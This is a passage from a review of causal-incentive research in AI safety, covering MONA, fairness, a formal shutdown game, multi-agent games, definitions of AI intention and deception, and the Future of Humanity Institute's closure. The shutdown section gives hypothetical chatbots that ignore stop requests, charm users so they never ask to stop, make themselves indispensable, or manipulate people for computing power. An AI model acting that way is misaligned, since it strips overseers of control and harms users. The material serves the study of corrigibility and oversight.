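The MONA paper uses causal influence diagrams in one short section to explain why the method works. It proves directly from the diagrams that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. However, the same analysis shows that the MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad action will turn out well.

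Under the paper's theorem, the agent also has a control incentive on the present state. This does not match the definition in *Agent Incentives*, because in the paper's equations the action comes after that state and cannot change it. The paper informally explains a control incentive as a gain from controlling the variable directly, which is closer to value of control. The result about later states holds under either definition.

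The training method has other sources too. Farquhar and colleagues describe Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" as having a similar aim, and they build on research that rewards a model for each step of its work. They cite the path-specific paper, thank Everitt for conversations about applying the framework, and point out that the redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, is a special case of MONA. But they never compute a path-specific objective, and the training needs no causal graph.

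A path-specific objective removes only the paths through the delicate part of the environment, so the designer must know where those paths run. MONA removes every path through the future and relies on the overseer's approval to replace the useful ones. MONA therefore needs much less causal knowledge, but it gives up more of what the agent could have learned.

### Fair labels and unfair predictions

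*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that a program can create a gap between groups that is absent from the outcomes it learns to predict. Unfair predictions therefore don't always come from unfair training data, though people often blame the data. Carolyn Ashurst was at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and the other co-authors, Silvia Chiappa and Everitt, were at DeepMind.

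Their measure compares two gaps, each of which is a difference between the averages for two groups:

introduced gap = size of the gap in predictions − size of the gap in real outcomes

The program introduces unfairness, in this sense, if the result is positive. The graph allows an incentive to introduce unfairness if at least one input is useful for the prediction, by the open-path test from *Agent Incentives*, and is also connected by an open path to the sensitive attribute, such as gender. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete. Many graphs meet it, so it rarely rules the incentive out.

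Some programs do best by reporting the average outcome for people with the same inputs, as happens when training penalises squared errors. For these programs, the incentive also requires that the sensitive attribute is missing from the inputs and has value of information.

Their example is a program that predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an initial test. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. Whatever their gender, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of people with low aptitude pass the final test. The initial test is biased, because all men with high aptitude pass it but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. People with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time.

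Men and women therefore do equally well in the final test. But a failed initial test means different things for the two groups, since a man who fails certainly has low aptitude and a woman who fails may simply have been unlucky. A program that doesn't know a person's gender has to treat them alike. Working through the probabilities gives these predicted chances of passing the final test:

| | Program without gender | Program with gender |
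|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Average for women | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Giving the program gender as an input lets it correct for the biased test, which removes the gap of 0.04 it otherwise introduces. Gender is useful here because gender and aptitude both affect the initial test, so knowing the test result opens a path in the graph from gender through aptitude to the final outcome.

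Ashurst and colleagues prove that, for this type of program, adding the sensitive attribute always removes the incentive. But the law may forbid this remedy, which also slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test, and they might reasonably object. It also may not help if the program has to output "pass" or "fail". In the music example, such a program predicts success for everyone who passed the initial test and failure for everyone else, whether or not gender is an input, so the gap stays at 0.05.

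This advice is the opposite of that in *Agent Incentives*, where Everitt and colleagues suggested withholding an input from the grade predictor. The two papers use different standards of fairness. Giving the music program gender as an input makes it fair between the groups, because it equalises the averages for men and women. The program is still counterfactually unfair to a talented woman who failed the initial test, because she would have received a much higher prediction had she been a man.

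The team generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each criterion to find out how often a permitted incentive actually exists. The best predictor introduced a gap of more than 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general criterion and in 16% of those that met the stricter one. Random models may not resemble real admissions or hiring, but the result suggests that these incentives don't depend on rare coincidences.

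### The shutdown game

The third application returns to the off switch. In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors, including Armstrong, called an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction and does not manipulate the people who give it. They did not find a design that met all their requirements. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses causal influence diagrams to define a related property precisely and compare proposed designs.

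In their model, which Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game, the agent makes two decisions:

first decision → overseer's request → second decision → shutdown → overseer's utility

The agent's first decision covers everything it does before a possible request to shut down, and its second is how it responds to that request. Shutdown is a separate variable because an agent might try to obey and fail, for example if it has already created other agents that carry on its work. Carey and Everitt treat the overseer's behaviour as a chance variable, so the overseer need not be rational. They set the utility of a neutral outcome to 0, and call an agent beneficial if the overseer's expected utility is at least 0.

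Three conditions together guarantee benefit:

- **Obedience.** If the overseer requests shutdown, the agent and anything it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The overseer requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with the agent switched off.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would give the overseer an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof divides the situations the overseer might be in into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than shutdown. A vigilant overseer asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does, so the overseer gets the utility of shutdown. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so the overseer does no worse than that whatever happens. Averaging over both groups gives

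expected utility ≥ expected utility of shutdown ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from vigilance and obedience, and the second is caution.

A chatbot that tries to keep people talking shows how each condition can fail. Suppose that half its users gain 1 from a longer conversation and the other half lose 3, and that shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. If all three conditions hold, the second half ask it to stop and it does, so the average utility is 0.5. The failure of any one condition can reduce the average to −1:

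- **No obedience.** When a user asks it to stop, the chatbot opens a new window and carries on.
- **No vigilance.** It charms the users it harms, and they never ask it to stop.
- **No caution.** It makes itself so indispensable that shutdown would cost every user 5. Losing 3 is now the better option, so even vigilant users don't ask.

The guarantee does not rule out every kind of manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the overall result is good enough, a vigilant overseer has no reason to shut the agent down.

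An agent could also shut down at the right moments without taking instructions, by working out what the overseer wants. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment. With caution, it also guarantees benefit, and it doesn't require constant supervision. But it can leave people with no real control. One chatbot in the paper tricks its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask, so they always get the right result. If they came to want only obedience, the same behaviour would have a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

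Alexander Turner had suggested in 2020 that corrigibility is meant to prevent such cases, so that people stay in control if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this. An agent is obedient and keeps its overseer vigilant if and only if letting it run remains at least as good as shutdown after any change in what the overseer wants, provided the change does not make the overseer less vigilant.

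### Four algorithms

Carey and Everitt compare three existing designs with a new one:

| Algorithm | Method | What it achieves | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An extra reward makes up for what the agent would lose by shutting down | All three conditions, with obedience only to requests that can actually occur | The overseer stays vigilant, the agent remains able to shut down, and shutdown is never harmful |
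| Causal indifference | The agent prepares for both a request and no request, but ignores its own influence on which one comes | All three conditions | The overseer stays vigilant, the agent's plan is cautious, and obedience is possible |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The agent learns what the overseer wants and pursues it | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the overseer's values, sees what the overseer sees and controls its own shutdown, and the overseer makes no needless requests |
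| Constrained optimisation | The agent maximises any reward, subject to the three conditions | All three conditions | Some policy meets the conditions, and the agent can tell which ones do |

Armstrong described utility indifference in a 2010 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). This method removes the agent's incentive to influence whether it is asked to shut down, but the agent makes its first decision as if no request will come, so it may create other agents that won't shut down. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects this by making the agent plan both for getting a request and for not getting one. It is a path-specific objective that leaves out the path from the first decision to the request.

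Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to tell the overseer what they need to know. Carey and Everitt assume that an indifferent agent leaves the overseer vigilant, but they also give examples where this assumption fails. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does better in some simple settings, but it depends on correct assumptions about how people behave.

The new algorithm works by definition, because it only considers policies that meet all three conditions. It is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the overseer's true utility. If designers knew that utility, they could have the agent maximise it directly and would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will help. AI advisers could debate the agent's plans in front of the overseer to support vigilance, and a preference for small or reversible effects could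 encourage caution. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and it is unclear how much protection an approximation would give. "Shutdown" also needs a definition for a system that runs an electricity network, where cutting the power could be dangerous.

### What designers would need to know

None of the three papers by Carey and Everitt tested its method on a deployed system. In his 2024 thesis, Carey calls the theory's use in safe AI design a partial success and finds only a handful of practical follow-ups. One possible reason is that designers lack the causal knowledge the theory requires. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, they need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a model of how users' tastes would develop without it. Most advanced AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

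A theorem by Richens and Everitt offers some hope, since it implies that agents which cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Carey replies that real systems are not that general. Even if they had such models, the knowledge might be spread over millions of weights, where designers couldn't easily find or change it. A redesigned system might also perform worse than the original.

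The criteria also show only whether an incentive can be present, but many safety questions depend on how strong it is. For example, an obedient agent must shut down every time it is asked, so knowing that the request has some effect isn't enough. Carey therefore recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

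The third limitation he gives is that the definitions, including that of an instrumental control incentive, compare worlds that cannot both occur. This doesn't affect tests that use the graph alone, but measuring an incentive's strength requires further assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

Everitt had defended a more modest purpose for the theory two years earlier. In the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post about a causal definition of agents, a reader who had found that working out causal graphs took a lot of resources asked how many this method would need. Everitt answered that the main value of this and other work on causal influence diagrams was "conceptual clarification", and that the existence of practical algorithms for causal inference was "almost irrelevant". He later said this was slightly too strong, because it does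 matter that someone could in principle run the experiments. Carey commented that the post's definition showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

MONA supports both Everitt and Carey. It uses the theory much as Everitt described, to state precisely why short-sighted training removes one incentive and leaves another. It avoids Carey's first problem by using a method that needs no model of users or their preferences. The theorem does not predict how much cheating to expect, so the researchers had to train models and measure it. In the loan experiment, they measured it by changing the applicant's nationality and observing the decisions, which only requires control over the model's inputs.

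The most recent example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026), cites the theory only as description and designs incentives without causal influence diagrams. It defines a measure of how strongly an agent's behaviour responds to a change in incentive. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the resources the models could use raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

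## Games and deception in other university departments, from 2021

The tests in *Agent Incentives* assume a single agent. Even in Carey and Everitt's shutdown game, the overseer could react to the agent but not plan against it. From 2021, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford's computer science department worked with Tom Everitt of DeepMind on diagrams in which several agents pursue their own goals.

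This work did not depend on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and neither of its two main papers lists FHI as an affiliation. The second acknowledges British public research funding for Hammond's and Fox's doctorates and Wooldridge's fellowship. Ryan Carey, whom FHI employed until July 2022, co-wrote the second paper but not the first.

### Games as diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram is an influence diagram in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams in 2001 as a compact way to write down and solve games. The arrows show which variables carry information about which others, and need not be causal.

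*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a worker who wants a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system can see whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working.

- **The worker** gains 5 from being hired. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2.
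- **The firm** gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

The diagram's five nodes are the worker's temperament, the two decisions and the two utilities. Game theorists more often draw a tree, with a separate branch for every possible course of events. The tree for this game branches at seven points and needs extra markings to show which of them the hiring system cannot tell apart. The diagram shows this by having no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision.

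In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The firm does best to hire anyone who has more than a one-in-three chance of being a hard worker. This leads to three kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Worker's policy | Hiring system's policy | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Never goes to university | Hires everyone without a degree, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
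| Some study | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires every graduate and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody studies | Always goes to university | Hires every graduate and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

### Subgames and empty threats

Some of a game's equilibria may be less plausible than others. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) adapted two standard methods for excluding the less plausible ones, both of which the economist Reinhard Selten had devised for game trees.

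A subgame is a part of a game that an analyst can solve without solving the rest. To find subgames in a diagram, the analyst works out which agents need to know one another's policies. The analyst adds a node for one agent's policy, with an arrow into that agent's decision, and then applies the open-path test from *Agent Incentives* to the new node and a second agent's decision. If the node passes, the second agent needs to know the policy. In the job market, the firm needs to know who goes to university before it can interpret a degree, and the worker needs to know whether a degree will help, so the analyst cannot solve either decision alone.

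The 2023 paper has an example that does divide into subgames. A delivery robot in a warehouse moves quickly or slowly. A tidying robot sees its speed and decides whether to patrol. Moving quickly breaks something one time in three. A patrol repairs any damage but gets in the delivery robot's way half the time, in which case the delivery robot earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 5 for a quick delivery or 2 for a slow one, minus 3 if it broke something. The tidying robot earns 6 if everything ends up in good repair, minus 1 if it patrolled. On average, this gives:

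| Delivery robot | Tidying robot | Delivery robot's utility | Tidying robot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | Stays put | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Stays put | 2 | 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the tidying robot always patrols and the delivery robot always moves quickly. But patrolling after a slow delivery would lower the tidying robot's payoff by 1, so this part of its policy is an empty threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring every agent to act well in every subgame, including those that normal play never reaches. In such an equilibrium, the tidying robot patrols only after a quick delivery, and the delivery robot earns 2 at either speed.

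Selten's other refinement, trembling hand perfection, breaks the tie. It requires each policy to remain the best one when the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Moving quickly earns slightly more than 2 if the tidying robot sometimes forgets to patrol, and moving slowly earns slightly less than 2 if it sometimes patrols when it shouldn't, so the delivery robot moves quickly.

Hammond and colleagues proved that converting a diagram into a tree preserves both kinds of equilibrium. But the diagram can contain more subgames than the tree, which makes some games much faster to solve. In a 2023 test, pairs of agents played a coin-matching game while another agent won only if every coin showed heads. Each pair forms a subgame in the diagram, whereas the tree has no smaller subgames. With nine agents, solving the game from the diagram was about a thousand times faster than from the tree. The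 researchers designed this game to show the advantage, and they would get little or no speedup in a game like the job market, which has no smaller subgames in either form.

### Causal games and mechanism variables

A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent causal relationships no matter which policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has equations, as a structural causal influence model does.

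In a game, unlike in an ordinary causal model, an intervention on one variable can change other parts of the model, because agents who learn of it may adopt new policies. The intervention's effect therefore depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies.

Hammond and colleagues give each variable in the game a mechanism variable. For a decision, this is the agent's policy, and for any other variable, it is the rule or set of probabilities that determines the variable's value. An arrow from a mechanism variable to a policy means that the agent takes that mechanism into account when choosing the policy. These arrows can form loops, as in the job market, where each policy depends on the other. An intervention that everyone knows about in advance changes a mechanism variable, and the other agents can respond. A secret intervention changes only the ordinary variable,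 so the other agents' policies stay the same.

Suppose a lottery now decides who goes to university, and sends half of all workers whatever their temperament. If the firm knows this, a degree tells it nothing. Every applicant has a one-in-two chance of being a hard worker, so the hiring system hires them all. The average cost of university is 1.5, and half the workers pay it:

5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25

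If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, the hiring system keeps its old policy, and the result depends on which equilibrium the players were in. The same payoffs then give:

| Equilibrium before the lottery | Worker's utility, firm informed | Worker's utility, firm not informed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 4.25 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Some study | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Everybody studies | 4.25 | 1.75 to 3.25 |

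The ranges arise because an equilibrium doesn't fully determine how the firm would treat people it never expects to meet, such as graduates when nobody studies. No equilibrium of the original game includes the lottery's policy, so observing normal play would not reveal the answer.

### What a game tree leaves out

An economist could also analyse the announced lottery by drawing and solving a new tree. Other questions are harder to ask with a tree because it puts all events in a single order, so an intervention can make an event depend only on earlier ones.

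In the warehouse example, the tidying robot cannot see whether anything has broken, so a tree may place its patrol decision before the breakage. It then makes no sense to ask, in that tree, what would happen if a sensor told the robot about breakages before it decided, because the breakage hasn't happened yet. In the causal game, one can ask this by adding an arrow from breakage to the patrol decision. The arrow creates no loop, because patrolling does not affect whether the delivery robot breaks something.

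With the sensor, the tidying robot patrols only after a breakage. If the delivery robot moves quickly, the expected utilities are:

- delivery robot: ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × ½ × (5 − 3) ≈ 3.67
- tidying robot: ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 5 ≈ 5.67

Moving slowly would still earn the delivery robot only 2, so it moves quickly. Both robots earn more than they did without the sensor, when they earned 2 and 5. A second tree with the breakage first would give the same answer, but only after one had established that the two events can change places. The diagram includes this causal fact, which is missing from the original tree.

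Counterfactuals cause a similar difficulty, because two trees can have the same probabilities under every policy but imply different things about what would have happened, unless all the randomness comes at the start.

The tests for incentives do not transfer directly to games. More information never hurts a single agent, since the agent can ignore it, but it can hurt an agent in a game, because the other agents may know that agent is better informed and act differently. An incentive may also exist in one equilibrium but not in another. Hammond and colleagues' priority for future work was to extend the tests to several agents.

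### The PyCID library

In *PyCID* (2021), Fox, Everitt, Carey, Eric Langlois and colleagues introduced a free Python library for drawing and solving these diagrams. A user lists the arrows, assigns each decision and utility to an agent, and supplies the probabilities and payoffs. According to the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page, the library can then find optimal policies and Nash equilibria, calculate the effects of interventions and check the graphical criteria for incentives. It covers predictions and interventions, but not counterfactuals.

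Development of PyCID appears to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, dates the last change to the code to 19 September 2023 and counted 14 open issues in 2025. GitPedia's *Pycid* page, updated in May 2026, still lists a version from that day as the latest release. The owners have not archived the project, and anyone can still use the code. The last change came seven months before FHI closed, so the closure does not explain why updates ended.

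### Intention and deception

Whether a machine deceives someone depends partly on what it intends, and researchers can use causal games to define intention without looking inside the machine. Hammond and colleagues adapted a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under the adapted definition, an agent intends an outcome of its decision if the outcome is possible, no other possible outcome is better for the agent, and some alternative decision would have been at least as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

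Suppose the delivery robot moves quickly and the tidying robot patrols. If the tidying robot were guaranteed the utility it gets from patrolling, it could stay put and lose nothing, so it intends to get that utility. If only the obstruction of the delivery robot were guaranteed, the tidying robot would still need to patrol, so the obstruction is a side effect.

To test whether an agent intended an outcome, the analyst changes the agent's decision while keeping the outcome fixed. An instrumental control incentive is based on the reverse comparison.

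The same paper adapts a measure of blame. It multiplies the increase in the chance of a bad outcome by a factor that shrinks if avoiding the outcome would have left the agent worse off. The delivery robot's blame for breakages is one third, because moving quickly raises the chance of a breakage from zero to a third, and the robot would have done just as well by moving slowly.

Researchers at Imperial College London used structural causal games to define deception. Francis Ward, Francesco Belardinelli and Francesca Toni worked with Everitt on a paper for NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly, they say that one agent deceives another about a statement if:

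- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision
- the other agent believes the statement, and the statement is false
- it does not believe the statement itself.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if the statement affects what the agent does, and the agent acts as it would if it had observed that the statement was true. This definition avoids the question of whether a neural network has beliefs in any deeper sense.

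A possible problem with this approach is that a behavioural test of belief can treat a calculated risk as a false belief, as the job market example shows. Suppose everybody studies and the firm rejects anyone without a degree. A lazy worker goes to university only to get the job. The firm hires this worker, as it would if it could see that the worker was hard-working, but it would have rejected someone it knew to be lazy. All three conditions hold, so the lazy worker deceives the firm. Yet the firm is not mistaken about the odds. Half of all graduates are lazy, and hiring them all is still its best policy.

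Matt MacDermott joined the same four researchers for a paper on intention at AAMAS 2024, a conference on multi-agent systems. They define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and relate it to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Both papers apply their definitions to reinforcement-learning agents and language models as well as to small games.

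### When several agents act as one

All these definitions assume that the analyst already knows which parts of a system are the agents. Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a case where the choice changes the answer. Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward that each action will bring:

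- action → state → reward
- action → critic's prediction → actor's utility

The actor's utility is the prediction, and no path leads from the action through the state to the prediction. By the test in *Agent Incentives*, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Neither does the critic, whose choice does not affect the state. But the whole system seems to steer the state towards higher rewards. Kenton and colleagues had suggested in *Discovering Agents* that one could also draw the system as a single agent maximising reward, but they did not explain what justified this.

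The mechanism variables explain this. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and another a reward of 3. The critic learns these values, and the actor takes the second action. If the environment changes so that the first action brings 5, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the first. So the critic's policy depends on how the environment produces rewards, and the actor's policy depends on the critic's.

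Jørgensen and colleagues call a simpler model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and translating the new equilibrium into the simpler model's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then solving the simpler model. They prove that the single-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of a one-step actor-critic system, and that its agent maximises the true reward. In that diagram the path to utility does run through the state, so the incentive reappears.

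This helps with Carey's Q-learning example, where redefining the utility removed an incentive from the diagram. An analyst who finds no incentive in any of the parts still has to check whether the parts together form an agent that has one. The result relies on an accurate critic, however. If a real critic underestimates the value of an action that the actor never tries, the actor may never learn that the action yields more reward, and the system will not maximise reward.

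Under the definition of an agent, anything counts as maximising a constant utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy varies with its circumstances. They prove that a group whose members never adjust their policies cannot form a non-trivial agent, as long as the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. They describe this as a first example of a theorem ruling out collective agency, and a fuller theory has yet to be worked out.

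### Countries as agents

Their other example asks whether a country that votes behaves like a single agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen has the utility

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Taxes or campaigns can lower a, which makes pollution less attractive. The simpler model gives each country a utility of the same form, with its own A, B and D, and predicts that the country will choose

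q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The researchers changed the citizens' preferences many times and trained a neural network to translate each change into new values for the countries. They then compared the predicted pollution with the outcome of the citizens' vote. As a baseline, they used a prediction that nothing would change.

| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
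|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method chooses the level with the highest total utility for a country's citizens, and charges each voter for the loss their vote causes others. Its good score is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model uses for a country. The main uncertainty was whether the neural network could learn the translation. The median vote is a better test because it doesn't add up utilities, and countries that used it still behaved much like agents.

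Under the random dictator method, one randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone. The simpler model predicts a single level of pollution for each country, so it is bound to miss much of the variation this causes. The poor score may therefore reflect the randomness of the outcome as much as any lack of a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism.

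The paper continues the Oxford work through Hammond, now at the Cooperative AI Foundation, but has no co-author from DeepMind. It began during Frederik Hytting Jørgensen's research fellowship with the Pivotal programme.

### An extension for economics

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Sebastian Benthall (International Computer Science Institute and New York University) and Alan Lujan (Johns Hopkins University) extend the framework, aiming to model economies in which people and computer systems exchange data. They cite the work on reward tampering and recommender systems as background.

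The extended structural causal influence model can include limits on a decision, such as a rule that nobody may spend more than they have. It can also leave some inputs open, with no probabilities or equation, so that another model can supply them. Analysts can then build a large model from small ones, or split a large one to solve it faster.

Their introductory example is a person who lives for two periods. In the first, the person has savings and income, spends some of the money and invests the rest:

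- amount invested = savings + income − spending
- savings in the second period = return × amount invested

The best policy in the second period is to spend everything. Solving that period first gives the value of each invested pound, and the first decision can then be solved on its own because the amount invested is the only link between the two periods. Koller and Milch's diagrams similarly make games faster to solve by separating parts that can be solved independently.

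If such a model repeats over time, it becomes a structural causal decision process. Standard models of decisions under uncertainty assume an agent draws the correct conclusions from everything it has observed. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption, so they can represent an agent that has to choose what to remember and loses some utility by doing so. They also allow the agent's patience to vary, as economists often do when modeling saving.

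The extension covers only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave games to later work. They cite PyCID but are writing their own software, scikit-agent.

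## The closure of the institute and where its authors went

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began to shrink around the time Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Carey had left 21 months earlier. Of the theory's main authors, only Lewis Hammond is known to have still had a desk there.

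### Four years of decline

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine history from November 2024, dates the freeze to late 2020. The faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions, but FHI hired people for two or three years at a time, so a freeze could shrink it without dismissals. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. By June 2022, FHI had only as many staff as in 2017.

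Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The faculty then lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg adds that FHI lost the ability to update its own website that year.

Research on causal incentives continued throughout this period:

| Date | FHI | Causal incentive research |
|---|---|---|
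| 2020 | The faculty freezes hiring and fundraising | Carey begins a doctorate in statistics |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford | *Agent Incentives* comes out |
| Summer 2022 | Staff numbers are back to their 2017 level | Carey leaves FHI and becomes an intern at DeepMind |
| 2023 | Oxford suspends FHI's director for several months, and the faculty later decides not to renew contracts | Papers on human control, causal games and deception come out |
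| April 2024 | FHI closes | Carey is finishing his thesis |
| May 2024 | | Everitt presents new work with Jonathan Richens at ICLR, a machine-learning conference |

Hammond, who co-wrote the papers on causal games, joined FHI in 2019. He told Ough that staff were "in this weird limbo for ages". In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk to tell him that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer.

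### Explanations for the closure

Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Ough describes a more serious case, in which Jan Kulveit of FHI had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the grant would have paid for outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept, so the project did not expand. FHI was therefore limited in these years more by needing permission to raise and spend money than by a lack of it.

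Sandberg also admits that FHI made mistakes. It put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

Some of the people Ough quotes are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

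Two other disputes did more damage. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter to FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom says it set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

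These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. By its later years, FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, had survived the faculty's rules.

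In January 2023, Bostrom, FHI's director, published an email from 1996 in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He published an apology with it. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated, which left FHI without its director. Staff could not find out what would happen to FHI, because the university considered this a matter for the director. In August 2023, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

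The scandal cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. It could have influenced the final decision, but Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him it had not.

To save FHI, its senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. Ough reports that some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics.

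Oxford has said little about the closure. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the statement it had issued at the time. In it, Oxford said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review, but it gave no reason for the decision. It also recognised FHI's contribution to the field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty's chair from 2018 declined to comment.

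Almost all the detailed evidence, including most of the criticism of FHI, therefore comes from people connected with the institute. They disagree about how to divide the blame between the faculty and Bostrom, but describe the same administrative breakdown. None of them suggests that Oxford objected to the quality of FHI's technical research on AI or to its work with DeepMind.

### FHI's safety researchers and DeepMind

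Sandberg's 92-page report never mentions Carey, the working group or causal influence diagrams. It describes FHI's teams on biological risk and AI governance, but not the technical AI safety team that Carey led from 2019 to 2022, according to his CV. It does discuss individual safety researchers and their ideas, including utility indifference, corrigibility and interruptible agents, which the causal work later analysed.

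DeepMind hardly appears in the report either. Sandberg describes FHI's collaboration with the reinsurance company Amlin, which he believes was the philosophy department's first with industry. Amlin provided £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on the risks of relying on shared mathematical models. Sandberg mentions no comparable agreement with DeepMind.

The connections were through individuals instead. A photograph in the report shows Everitt working on technical AI safety with Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Jan Leike in 2016, according to its caption. Everitt therefore knew FHI's safety researchers at least three years before the conversations about causal models that Carey remembers. Leike spent time at FHI and later moved to DeepMind. DeepMind helped to fund his paper with Armstrong on learning a reward function, so some funding did follow these personal contacts.

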